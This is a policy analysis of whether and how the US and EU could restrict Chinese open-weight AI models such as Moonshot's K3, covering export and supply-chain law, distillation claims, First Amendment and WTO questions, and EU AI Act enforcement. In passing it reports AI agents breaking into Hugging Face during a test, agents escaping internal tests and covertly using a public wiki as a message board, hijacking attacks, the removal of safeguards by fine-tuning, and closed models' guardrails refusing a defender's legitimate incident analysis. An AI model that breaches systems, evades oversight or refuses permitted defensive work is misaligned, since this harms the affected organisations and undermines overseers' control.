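Just Security recommends using the legal powers of the Commerce Department's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, created under Executive Order 13873. Commerce seems to have had the same idea earlier. According to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, which cites Axios, officials drafted rules in the summer of 2025 based on the department's authority over supply chains.

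To block a transaction under the programme, Commerce must find that the technology comes from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. It must also find that the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. Unlike the Entity List, the programme can directly forbid Americans to buy or use a technology. Just Security suggests using it to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese companies' own services.

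#### Kaspersky: one company

In June 2024, the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. National Law Review's *Commerce Issues First “Final Determination” Under ICTS Supply Chain Rules* (2024) notes that this was the first final decision under the department's supply chain rules for information and communications technology and services (ICTS).

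The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the department's reasons:

- Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the Russian security service when asked. Kaspersky didn't dispute this.
- Antivirus software has access to everything on a computer, so Kaspersky's engineers could use it to collect sensitive data.
- Russia could use the software's regular updates to install malware.
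- Other companies build Kaspersky's code into their own products, so customers may not know they have it.

The department accepted that Kaspersky's software might be good at catching viruses but considered this irrelevant because Russia could use the software to harm the United States. This is the clearest official precedent for restricting a product regardless of how well it performs. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but the department said that wouldn't help while employees in Russia still had access.

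A similar decision against Moonshot would fit its hosted service fairly well, since users send their data to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, which can change the model at any time. It would fit downloaded weights less well, because they don't send data back to Moonshot or update themselves, and a company can test each new release before installing it. The point about other companies' products still applies, since many users of Cursor's Composer 2 presumably didn't know that it was built on a Moonshot model.

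Cases like this are slow. The Justice Department referred Kaspersky to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce issued a subpoena in May 2022 and a preliminary decision in October 2023, then considered Kaspersky's reply before announcing the ban in June 2024, almost three years after the referral. International Trade Insights reports that Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July, only a month after the announcement. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 within about a year, so a case about a specific model would probably end long after most people had stopped using it. A case against the whole company would avoid this problem.

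#### Connected vehicles: a class of technology

In January 2025, Commerce used the programme to restrict a whole class of products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) covers technology in connected vehicles. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Finalizes Rule on Connected Vehicles With Supply Chain Links* (2025) explains that the rule applies to the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, and to the software that lets it drive itself. Companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction may not supply these without permission. Carmakers with close enough ties to either country may not sell new cars containing them in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

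The rule gave companies much longer notice than the Kaspersky ban did. It took effect in March 2025, but the restrictions on software start with cars of model year 2027 and those on hardware with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. For hardware without a model year, they start on 1 January 2029. Some importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply. JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* says the department can allow otherwise forbidden transactions through general or specific authorisations.

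Just Security prefers this approach for AI, with test results determining which models, developers and uses the rule covers. The article gives no thresholds, but the CAISI results can illustrate how such a rule might work. For example, Commerce could bar cloud companies from offering a Chinese model as an email agent if public hijacking attacks succeeded against it more than 5% of the time. Based on its July results, GLM-5.2 would pass. A model that failed could still be available for translation or for research on an isolated computer.

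Adding performance thresholds would go beyond both precedents, since neither the Kaspersky decision nor the vehicle rule sets one. A Chinese carmaker can't avoid the vehicle rule by scoring well on a security test. Thresholds would make the restriction narrower and easier to defend, but they would weaken the original argument. If the danger is that Beijing can give Moonshot orders, a good test result doesn't remove it. Just Security doesn't resolve this conflict. A government could do so by using jurisdiction alone for the most sensitive systems and test results for everything else.

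### The Entity List, import bans and government purchasing

Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List in response to distillation. Zhipu's case suggests that listing a company does little to keep its models out. Zhipu is on the list, but CAISI was able to download GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, and Just Security reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu models.

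Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would be much broader. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, and research collaboration with Chinese institutions. The ban has no capability threshold, so it would treat a small translation model the same as K3. If downloading weights counts as importing them, it would also apply to individual researchers and hobbyists. The president might restrict transactions involving Chinese models without a new law by declaring a national emergency. Just Security's article against a ban lists this among the options officials suggested in July.

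Limits on government use are easier to impose because the government, as the customer, can put conditions in its contracts. The order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is the main example so far. Supporters of wider restrictions think such limits cover too little. Just Security's August article argues that the line between sensitive and ordinary uses is unstable, because code that a startup writes may later end up with a defence contractor. That is true, but a contractor can check any code before using it, and code from American models needs checking too.

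### Distillation as a ground for restriction

Another argument for restricting Moonshot is based on the company's alleged conduct rather than the safety of K3. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the company of "industrial-scale" theft for using Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale while hiding the activity. He also said it had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used additional computing power in Thailand.

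The dates give some support to Moonshot's denial that distillation explains K3's performance. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's article against a ban, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late for distillation from it to have affected K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department's licence demand of 12 June, and access didn't return until 1 July, according to National Law Review. K3 came out on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had access to Fable 5 for a few days in June and about two weeks in July, unless it got access some other way.

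That argument applies only to Fable 5. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among those responsible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which reports that figure, also cites an unnamed source who says better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. The article says the safeguards have slowed Moonshot too. If so, both companies were probably getting something useful from American models, but this doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from those models or whether Fable 5 was involved.

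Even a proven case wouldn't obviously justify a national security restriction. Just Security's article against a ban calls it a "clear abuse" to use national security laws to protect a company's intellectual property. It says Anthropic should go to the International Trade Commission, an American agency that investigates unfair import practices, including the theft of trade secrets. The commission can order customs to exclude infringing goods and order companies to stop selling those already in the country. Anthropic would have to produce its evidence, and Moonshot could respond to it.

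That is a fairer process than an accusation from the White House, but it may not work for a downloaded model. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's authority covers physical goods but not digital files sent from abroad. Anthropic might have to sue in an ordinary court, where it could struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Beijing. This is a reason to consider sanctions on developers that have clearly broken the rules, but a weaker reason to stop Americans from using K3, because distillation doesn't make a model more likely to be hijacked or to write insecure code unless the model it learned from had those faults.

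## The view that foreign models should stay available

Much of the opposition to restricting Chinese models comes from American companies that already use them. Lindy, a startup with just over two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll until it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and has saved the company millions of dollars. That is near the top of the usual range for Chinese open models, which an OpenRouter employee says are 60 to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

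Some of that gap might reflect quality. But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares two models that had the same score on a general index of ability in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill AI use), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The paper also describes Chinese provinces offering to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, so part of K2.5's low price may come from a subsidy that could end. A copy of K2.5 on an American server doesn't get that subsidy, though, and is probably cheap mostly because the host didn't pay to train it.

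Open weights also let a company retrain a model for its own work. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that Thomson Reuters adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to review documents, which it previously did with Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, gave Kimi K3 further training and says the result beat the best American models on complex legal tasks. Harvey had earlier customised closed American models, so it had experience with the alternative.

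A company that runs a model's weights on its own machines keeps its data there, and nobody can take the model away. The advantage of guaranteed access became more obvious in June, when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of the Commerce Department's demand for a licence. According to National Law Review, President Macron warned President Trump at that month's G7 summit about the damage the United States would do if it could "turn off the switch" overnight.

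On 22 July, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies asked the administration not to block Chinese open-weight models. The Atlantic Council quotes their warning that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors wouldn't pay. In The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, founder Suhail Doshi predicts that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". That seems exaggerated, because most of them could switch to one of the cheaper American models, though it would cost them more than a Chinese one. Businesses that buy from Anthropic already use mostly cheaper models than Fable 5, which according to Nolan made up only 6% of the tokens they bought.

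### How much Americans use Chinese models

The highest figures come from OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate from July that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens US companies used there. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* puts the share at 58%, up from less than 10% in early 2025, with a brief peak of 63% in early July. The Decoder reports lower figures from CNBC, with Chinese models handling more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February and 46% at most. CNBC's figures probably cover a different group of users from the other two.

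Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports a more recent, worldwide count in which Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens between 5 and 11 October, and American models processed 19 trillion. More than a third of the tokens are not attributed to either country, so the real shares could be quite different.

Spending data look very different. Nolan cites Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, while 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. The 6.1% includes customers using American open models but excludes companies that run downloaded weights themselves. Both sets of numbers can be right if a fairly small group of companies sends enormous amounts of text through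 Chinese models. A ban would then hurt that group a lot but have little effect on most other businesses.

Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. Global Times' *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* attributes the number to the company's spring report and says it covers a year. The figure doesn't measure American use, or use at all, because one developer can download a model repeatedly and a cloud company can download it once for thousands of customers.

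The other claim is that 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton (2026) attributes this figure to a report. That report, Luong's paper, describes it as a rough estimate by one partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The figure is probably much too high. In a survey that the startups cited in their own letter, only about half of founders used open-weight models from any country.

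### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known example of defensive use comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two OpenAI models, running with lowered safety requirements in an internal test, broke into the company's systems, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. An independent review cited by Nolan found that about 700 AI agents took part over seven days. SC Media reports that Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions.

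Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that providers' guardrails on closed models blocked the company's requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Switching to a local copy of GLM-5.2 also kept the attacker's data, and the login credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a vetted model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

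The incident is good evidence that a defender sometimes needs a capable model that runs locally and doesn't refuse. It is weaker evidence that defenders need Chinese models in particular, because an American open-weight model of similar ability might have worked. In practice the choice was limited. Nolan cites a Hugging Face finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026.

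David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, drew a different conclusion. In ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), he argues that American developers should stop refusing tasks that Chinese models handle. They could also offer vetted security teams a version with fewer guardrails. Either change might have let Hugging Face use an American model, but Hugging Face would still have had to send credentials to another company during an attack.

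Other defenders besides Hugging Face use these models. In June, security leaders who wanted the government to lift its controls on Anthropic's models wrote that many of them used other models every day to audit software. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* lists Moonshot's Kimi 2.7 among their examples, along with several American models. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so these examples don't show whether defenders gain more than attackers do.

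### The industry letter and the interests behind it

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

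The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws. They accept that nobody can recall published weights or easily trace modified versions, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models.

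The letter doesn't mention China or foreign models. A company could agree with every sentence and still support a ban on K3, as long as American open-weight models stayed legal. The letter also proposes no test before release and no level of danger at which a developer should keep weights private. This is a serious omission, because "premature" implies that some restriction would eventually be timely. Amodei objected instead to the security argument, writing that broad access seemed "at least as likely" to help attackers more than defenders.

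Many signatories would profit from keeping Chinese models available. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that Replit, a coding company, builds its products on other companies' models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly fears a government that decides which models companies may offer. Nolan, summarising Reuters reporting, writes that by late August Microsoft, Amazon and Google were in early talks to host K3 and that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue. Nvidia had reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

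Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, stand to gain customers if cheap competitors disappear. The Next Web says the two have pushed hardest for curbs, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects a ban and OpenAI signed the letter. CrowdStrike also signed, even though it published the study of insecure code from DeepSeek-R1, which suggests it doesn't regard flaws in one model as a reason to restrict open weights generally.

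### Technology neutrality and displaced risk

In the Atlantic Council article, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm with AI investments, argues for technology neutrality, the principle that federal law should treat different types of technology even-handedly. He asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved and someone else hosts in Europe. He wants regulators to police "conduct, not code", prosecuting credential fraud and the theft of trade secrets and leaving published models alone.

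Any rule would have to answer the questions about derivatives. But neutrality between types of technology is mainly an argument against treating open models worse than closed ones. A rule against Chinese developers treats companies differently, which its supporters think is justified because Beijing can give Chinese companies orders. Policing conduct also works better against people who misuse a model than against a model with a hidden flaw.

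Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can move risk around without reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects three things to happen if a government blocks open-weight models and offers no supervised alternative:

- people use them anyway through informal channels,
- organisations become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and
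- demand moves to providers outside Western regulation.

Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes cites evidence from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using chatbots their organisations had prohibited. These examples show that people evade bans, but not how many would have used the product without one, so they can't show that a ban makes things worse overall. The argument is also strongest for countries with little computing power of their own, whereas an American company that lost access to K3 could turn to an American model, the kind of supervised alternative Gomes has in mind.

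Gomes adds that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. However, OpenAI can screen the examples or close the service, which nobody can do for downloaded weights. Gomes doesn't want openness to be unregulated, and proposes mechanisms in chips that would verify what people run on them.

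### Narrower measures

Procurement rules are the usual alternative to a ban. The Atlantic Council article accepts that the government may refuse to buy Chinese models or may favour American ones. Cotton would go further by extending the existing prohibitions on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and forbidding all federal contractors to use them, while also supporting American open models. Other private companies could still use any model. But a rule for contractors could affect far more than the contractors themselves because, as Cotton notes, defence companies write software with Cursor's tools, and Cursor built one of its models on the Chinese model Kimi.

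Another option is to advise companies on security. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that companies keep an inventory of every model they use, including its source, version, licence and hosting location. It also recommends that they test the exact model and set-up they plan to use, inspect the software that loads it and have a replacement ready. This advice is sensible for a bank with a security department, but a five-person startup may well ignore it.

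A government can also restrict particular uses, for example by barring an easily hijacked model from handling email while still allowing it to translate. This fits the test results better than a ban does. Neither this approach nor keeping K3 out of American offices would stop attackers from using the model.

Stricter rules could follow if the evidence changed. In 2024, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government to collect evidence on open-weight models, compare it with specified thresholds and act when the risks became significant enough. This amounts to a policy based on capability, with no mention of nationality.

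### Whether model weights are protected speech

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an author who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The courts treated the program's source code as expression because programmers read it and learn from it. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision isn't binding. Even if it were, it might not cover weights, because nobody reads a file of weights that way. This reading suits Mark and Scher's aim of having the government restrict dangerous models, but the distinction is reasonable.

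Another case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), points towards broader protection. A federal appeals court treated even machine-readable code as speech, but it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. If courts took this approach to weights, the government's reason for a restriction would matter most. A rule against models that can write working exploits would concern function, while a rule against K3 for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's positions would concern content, and courts rarely uphold content-based rules. CAISI's results on political bias may therefore be useful to buyers but risky as grounds for a ban.

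The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot itself probably couldn't bring such a challenge, but American users and hosts could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The most relevant recent ruling is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025, in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used a moderately demanding test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The law met that test because it kept China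 from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and the data it gathered.

The ruling shows that Congress can single out a company because a foreign adversary controls it. Like the Kaspersky decision, it applies more readily to Moonshot's hosted service than to downloaded weights, though Moonshot may have far fewer American users than TikTok. To restrict downloaded weights, the government would need another reason, such as hidden flaws or dangerous abilities, and evidence for it.

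### The emergency-powers exemption

A president who declared a national emergency to restrict Chinese models would be acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Berman Amendment, a later change to the act, bars the president from blocking the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly and whatever their format. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this amendment when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, because the ban would have blocked the videos and messages that users shared.

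No court appears to have decided whether weights count as informational materials. A published file of weights looks somewhat similar to the statute's examples, which include films, photographs and CD-ROMs, but the government could argue that a model is a tool. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material fully created before the transaction. Under that limit, downloaded weights might qualify, but a hosted model would not, because it writes its answers on request.

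The ICTS programme has the same weakness, because the executive order that created it relies on the same act. Antivirus software and cars caused little difficulty, and Commerce left Kaspersky's purely informational services out of its ban, but open weights would be a harder case. Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok, but the constitutional questions would remain. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce office that examines foreign technology, made this point before the 2025 ruling when he called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in remarks that CNAS reproduces.

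### Trade law and equal treatment

World Trade Organization rules generally require a country to treat imported products no worse than "like" products made domestically or imported from other countries. For services, the duty to match domestic treatment applies only in sectors a country has agreed to open. It isn't clear whether downloaded weights are a good, a service or neither. A hosted model looks more like a service, and the United States opened much of its computer services sector in the 1990s.

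Whether two products are alike depends largely on how closely they compete. K3 and Fable 5 compete for the same programmers, so China would have a good argument that they are alike. But in a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a health risk can make one product unlike another. Similarly, the United States could more easily justify treating two models differently if tests showed that one gave attackers more help than if the only difference was a head office in Beijing.

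Antigua challenged the American ban on internet gambling at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body agreed with the United States that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The American defense still failed because the United States couldn't show that the ban applied equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races. A country that barred a Chinese model for failing a cyber test would have the same problem if an equally dangerous American model stayed on sale.

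If weights count as goods, a mandatory test might also be a technical regulation, meaning a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics. Such rules may not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary, and countries should normally allow at least six months before they take effect. A rule can discriminate even if its wording is neutral. The United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which were mostly American, and lost a trade case over the ban in 2012. A test that covered only open-weight models could be found discriminatory for a similar reason, because the most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading American models are closed.

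The United States would probably invoke the security exception, which covers measures that a country considers necessary in a war or "other emergency in international relations". It maintains that only it can judge when the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed with that position since 2019, and in 2022 they rejected American security defences of steel tariffs and of a labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. Neither ruling had much effect, because the United States could appeal to an Appellate Body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. Retaliation is the more practical constraint. On 27 July, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the distillation allegations, before the United States had restricted anything.

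Testing every developer's models for capability avoids most of the trade problems and makes it easier to argue that the government is concerned about danger, not foreign viewpoints. But it creates another legal problem, because American developers, who do have First Amendment rights, would need permission to publish their models. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights are speech, provided that Congress creates it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required that film censors decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge promptly review their decisions. A testing office that could delay a release indefinitely would be vulnerable to challenge under that standard, whichever country the model came from.

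## Rules already in force in the European Union, China and South Korea

The European Union, China and South Korea already have AI rules that apply to both foreign and domestic developers. None of them keeps a model off the market solely because it is very capable. The EU gives developers of highly capable models extra duties, and its regulators can seek a model's withdrawal if they find a serious risk. South Korea takes a similar but lighter approach. China requires approval before a public launch, but it tests models for the content they produce rather than the damage they could do.

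### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, so the chapter covers practically every commercial chatbot.

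The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply regardless of where the company is based or whether Europeans get the model through a cloud service, an app or a download. Moonshot would therefore count as K3's provider if people in the EU can use the hosted service or download the weights.

Every provider must document how it built the model, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

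#### The 10^25 presumption and how to rebut it

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability trigger would be hard to apply without a number. Under the current legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, and the Commission can change the figure.

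The European Commission's *Article 52* and the FAQ set out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan their compute in advance, so the notification may be due before training ends.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence itself.
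3. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties count from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider gains nothing by arguing a weak case.

The provider bears the burden of proof, whereas *Freedman v. Maryland* placed it on American film censors. But the procedure doesn't stop a provider from releasing the model while the Commission decides, which makes it much less like censorship.

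#### Designation of models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as a sign of high impact. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

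This power could matter a lot for Chinese models. Moonshot reported that its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Using the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. The heavier duties would therefore apply to K2 only if the Commission designated it or found that its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models.

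#### What providers must then do

The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. These risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. However, the Act sets no minimum test score, and the provider doesn't need permission to launch the model.

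Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not. A provider that hasn't signed must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there by written mandate before it places a model on the market, a rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Officials then have someone in Europe to contact, but the appointment doesn't give them assets to seize if a company in Beijing refuses to pay a fine.

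#### Open-weight and derivative models

Developers of open-weight models don't have to provide the technical documentation or appoint a representative if they release the model under a free and open licence, publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

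The developer of a highly capable open-weight model therefore has the same duties as the developer of a closed one, and may find them harder to meet because users can remove the model's safeguards.

The Act also leaves a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, would have a provider's duties only if it passed that threshold, and those duties would be limited mainly to documenting its own changes. Somebody who removed K3's refusals with a small amount of retraining would fall far below the threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

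#### The Commission's powers

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This gives DeepSeek-R1's provider about eight more months, but K3 does not qualify for the later deadline.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, traces the Commission's powers to four articles of the Act:

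- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it demand access to a model and test it, or have someone else do so.
- Article 93 lets it tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 93* describes an order to withdraw a model as a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. These powers all apply to the provider, so a request to Moonshot wouldn't by itself require a European cloud company to stop hosting K3.

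Officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request, and can then make any commitments it offers binding. The European Commission says it prefers less formal compliance talks and holds its stronger powers in reserve. But Article 93 sets no minimum period between a request and a withdrawal, so businesses that depend on a model could have little warning.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

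The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said about ten developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions and roughly 20 companies had received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered independent testing, security and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

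Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) doesn't name the Chinese companies, so it isn't clear whether Moonshot or Zhipu was one of them.

The Commission has since concentrated on the two American developers. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said it had received an incident report. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

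The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

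Any such case would test how far the Act applies before a model goes on sale. The Act exempts some research, and the models in these incidents escaped during internal tests. But providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess those risks.

By early December, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company. There is no public sign that it has fined a provider, ordered a model off the market or designated a Chinese or American model as a systemic risk. The heavier duties can still apply, because a model above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute doesn't need a designation. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, and this list should eventually show which foreign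 models it has classified.

#### Whether developers have withheld models

No developer is publicly known to have kept a model out of the EU because of the duties that became enforceable in August. Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models might arrive a few weeks later than elsewhere while companies complete their paperwork.

The best-known absence, Apple's new assistant Siri AI, has a different cause. It is unavailable on iPhones in the EU because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Regulators want Apple to open its devices to rival assistants, which Apple argues would endanger users' security.

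Meta's licence for the open-weight Llama 3.2 models that handle images, released in 2024, excludes individuals and companies based in the EU. Meta adopted the restriction before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied and during a dispute over data protection, so it is weak evidence about the Act's effects. It does show that a developer can withhold legal permission to use a model even if it can't stop people from downloading it.

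#### The limits of enforcement

Much of the system depends on what providers report about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several policy groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and ask the EU to develop ways of checking claims about compute and test results. Self-reporting matters even for the threshold, because a developer usually knows far better than any regulator how much compute it used. A company that understated the figure might never attract attention.

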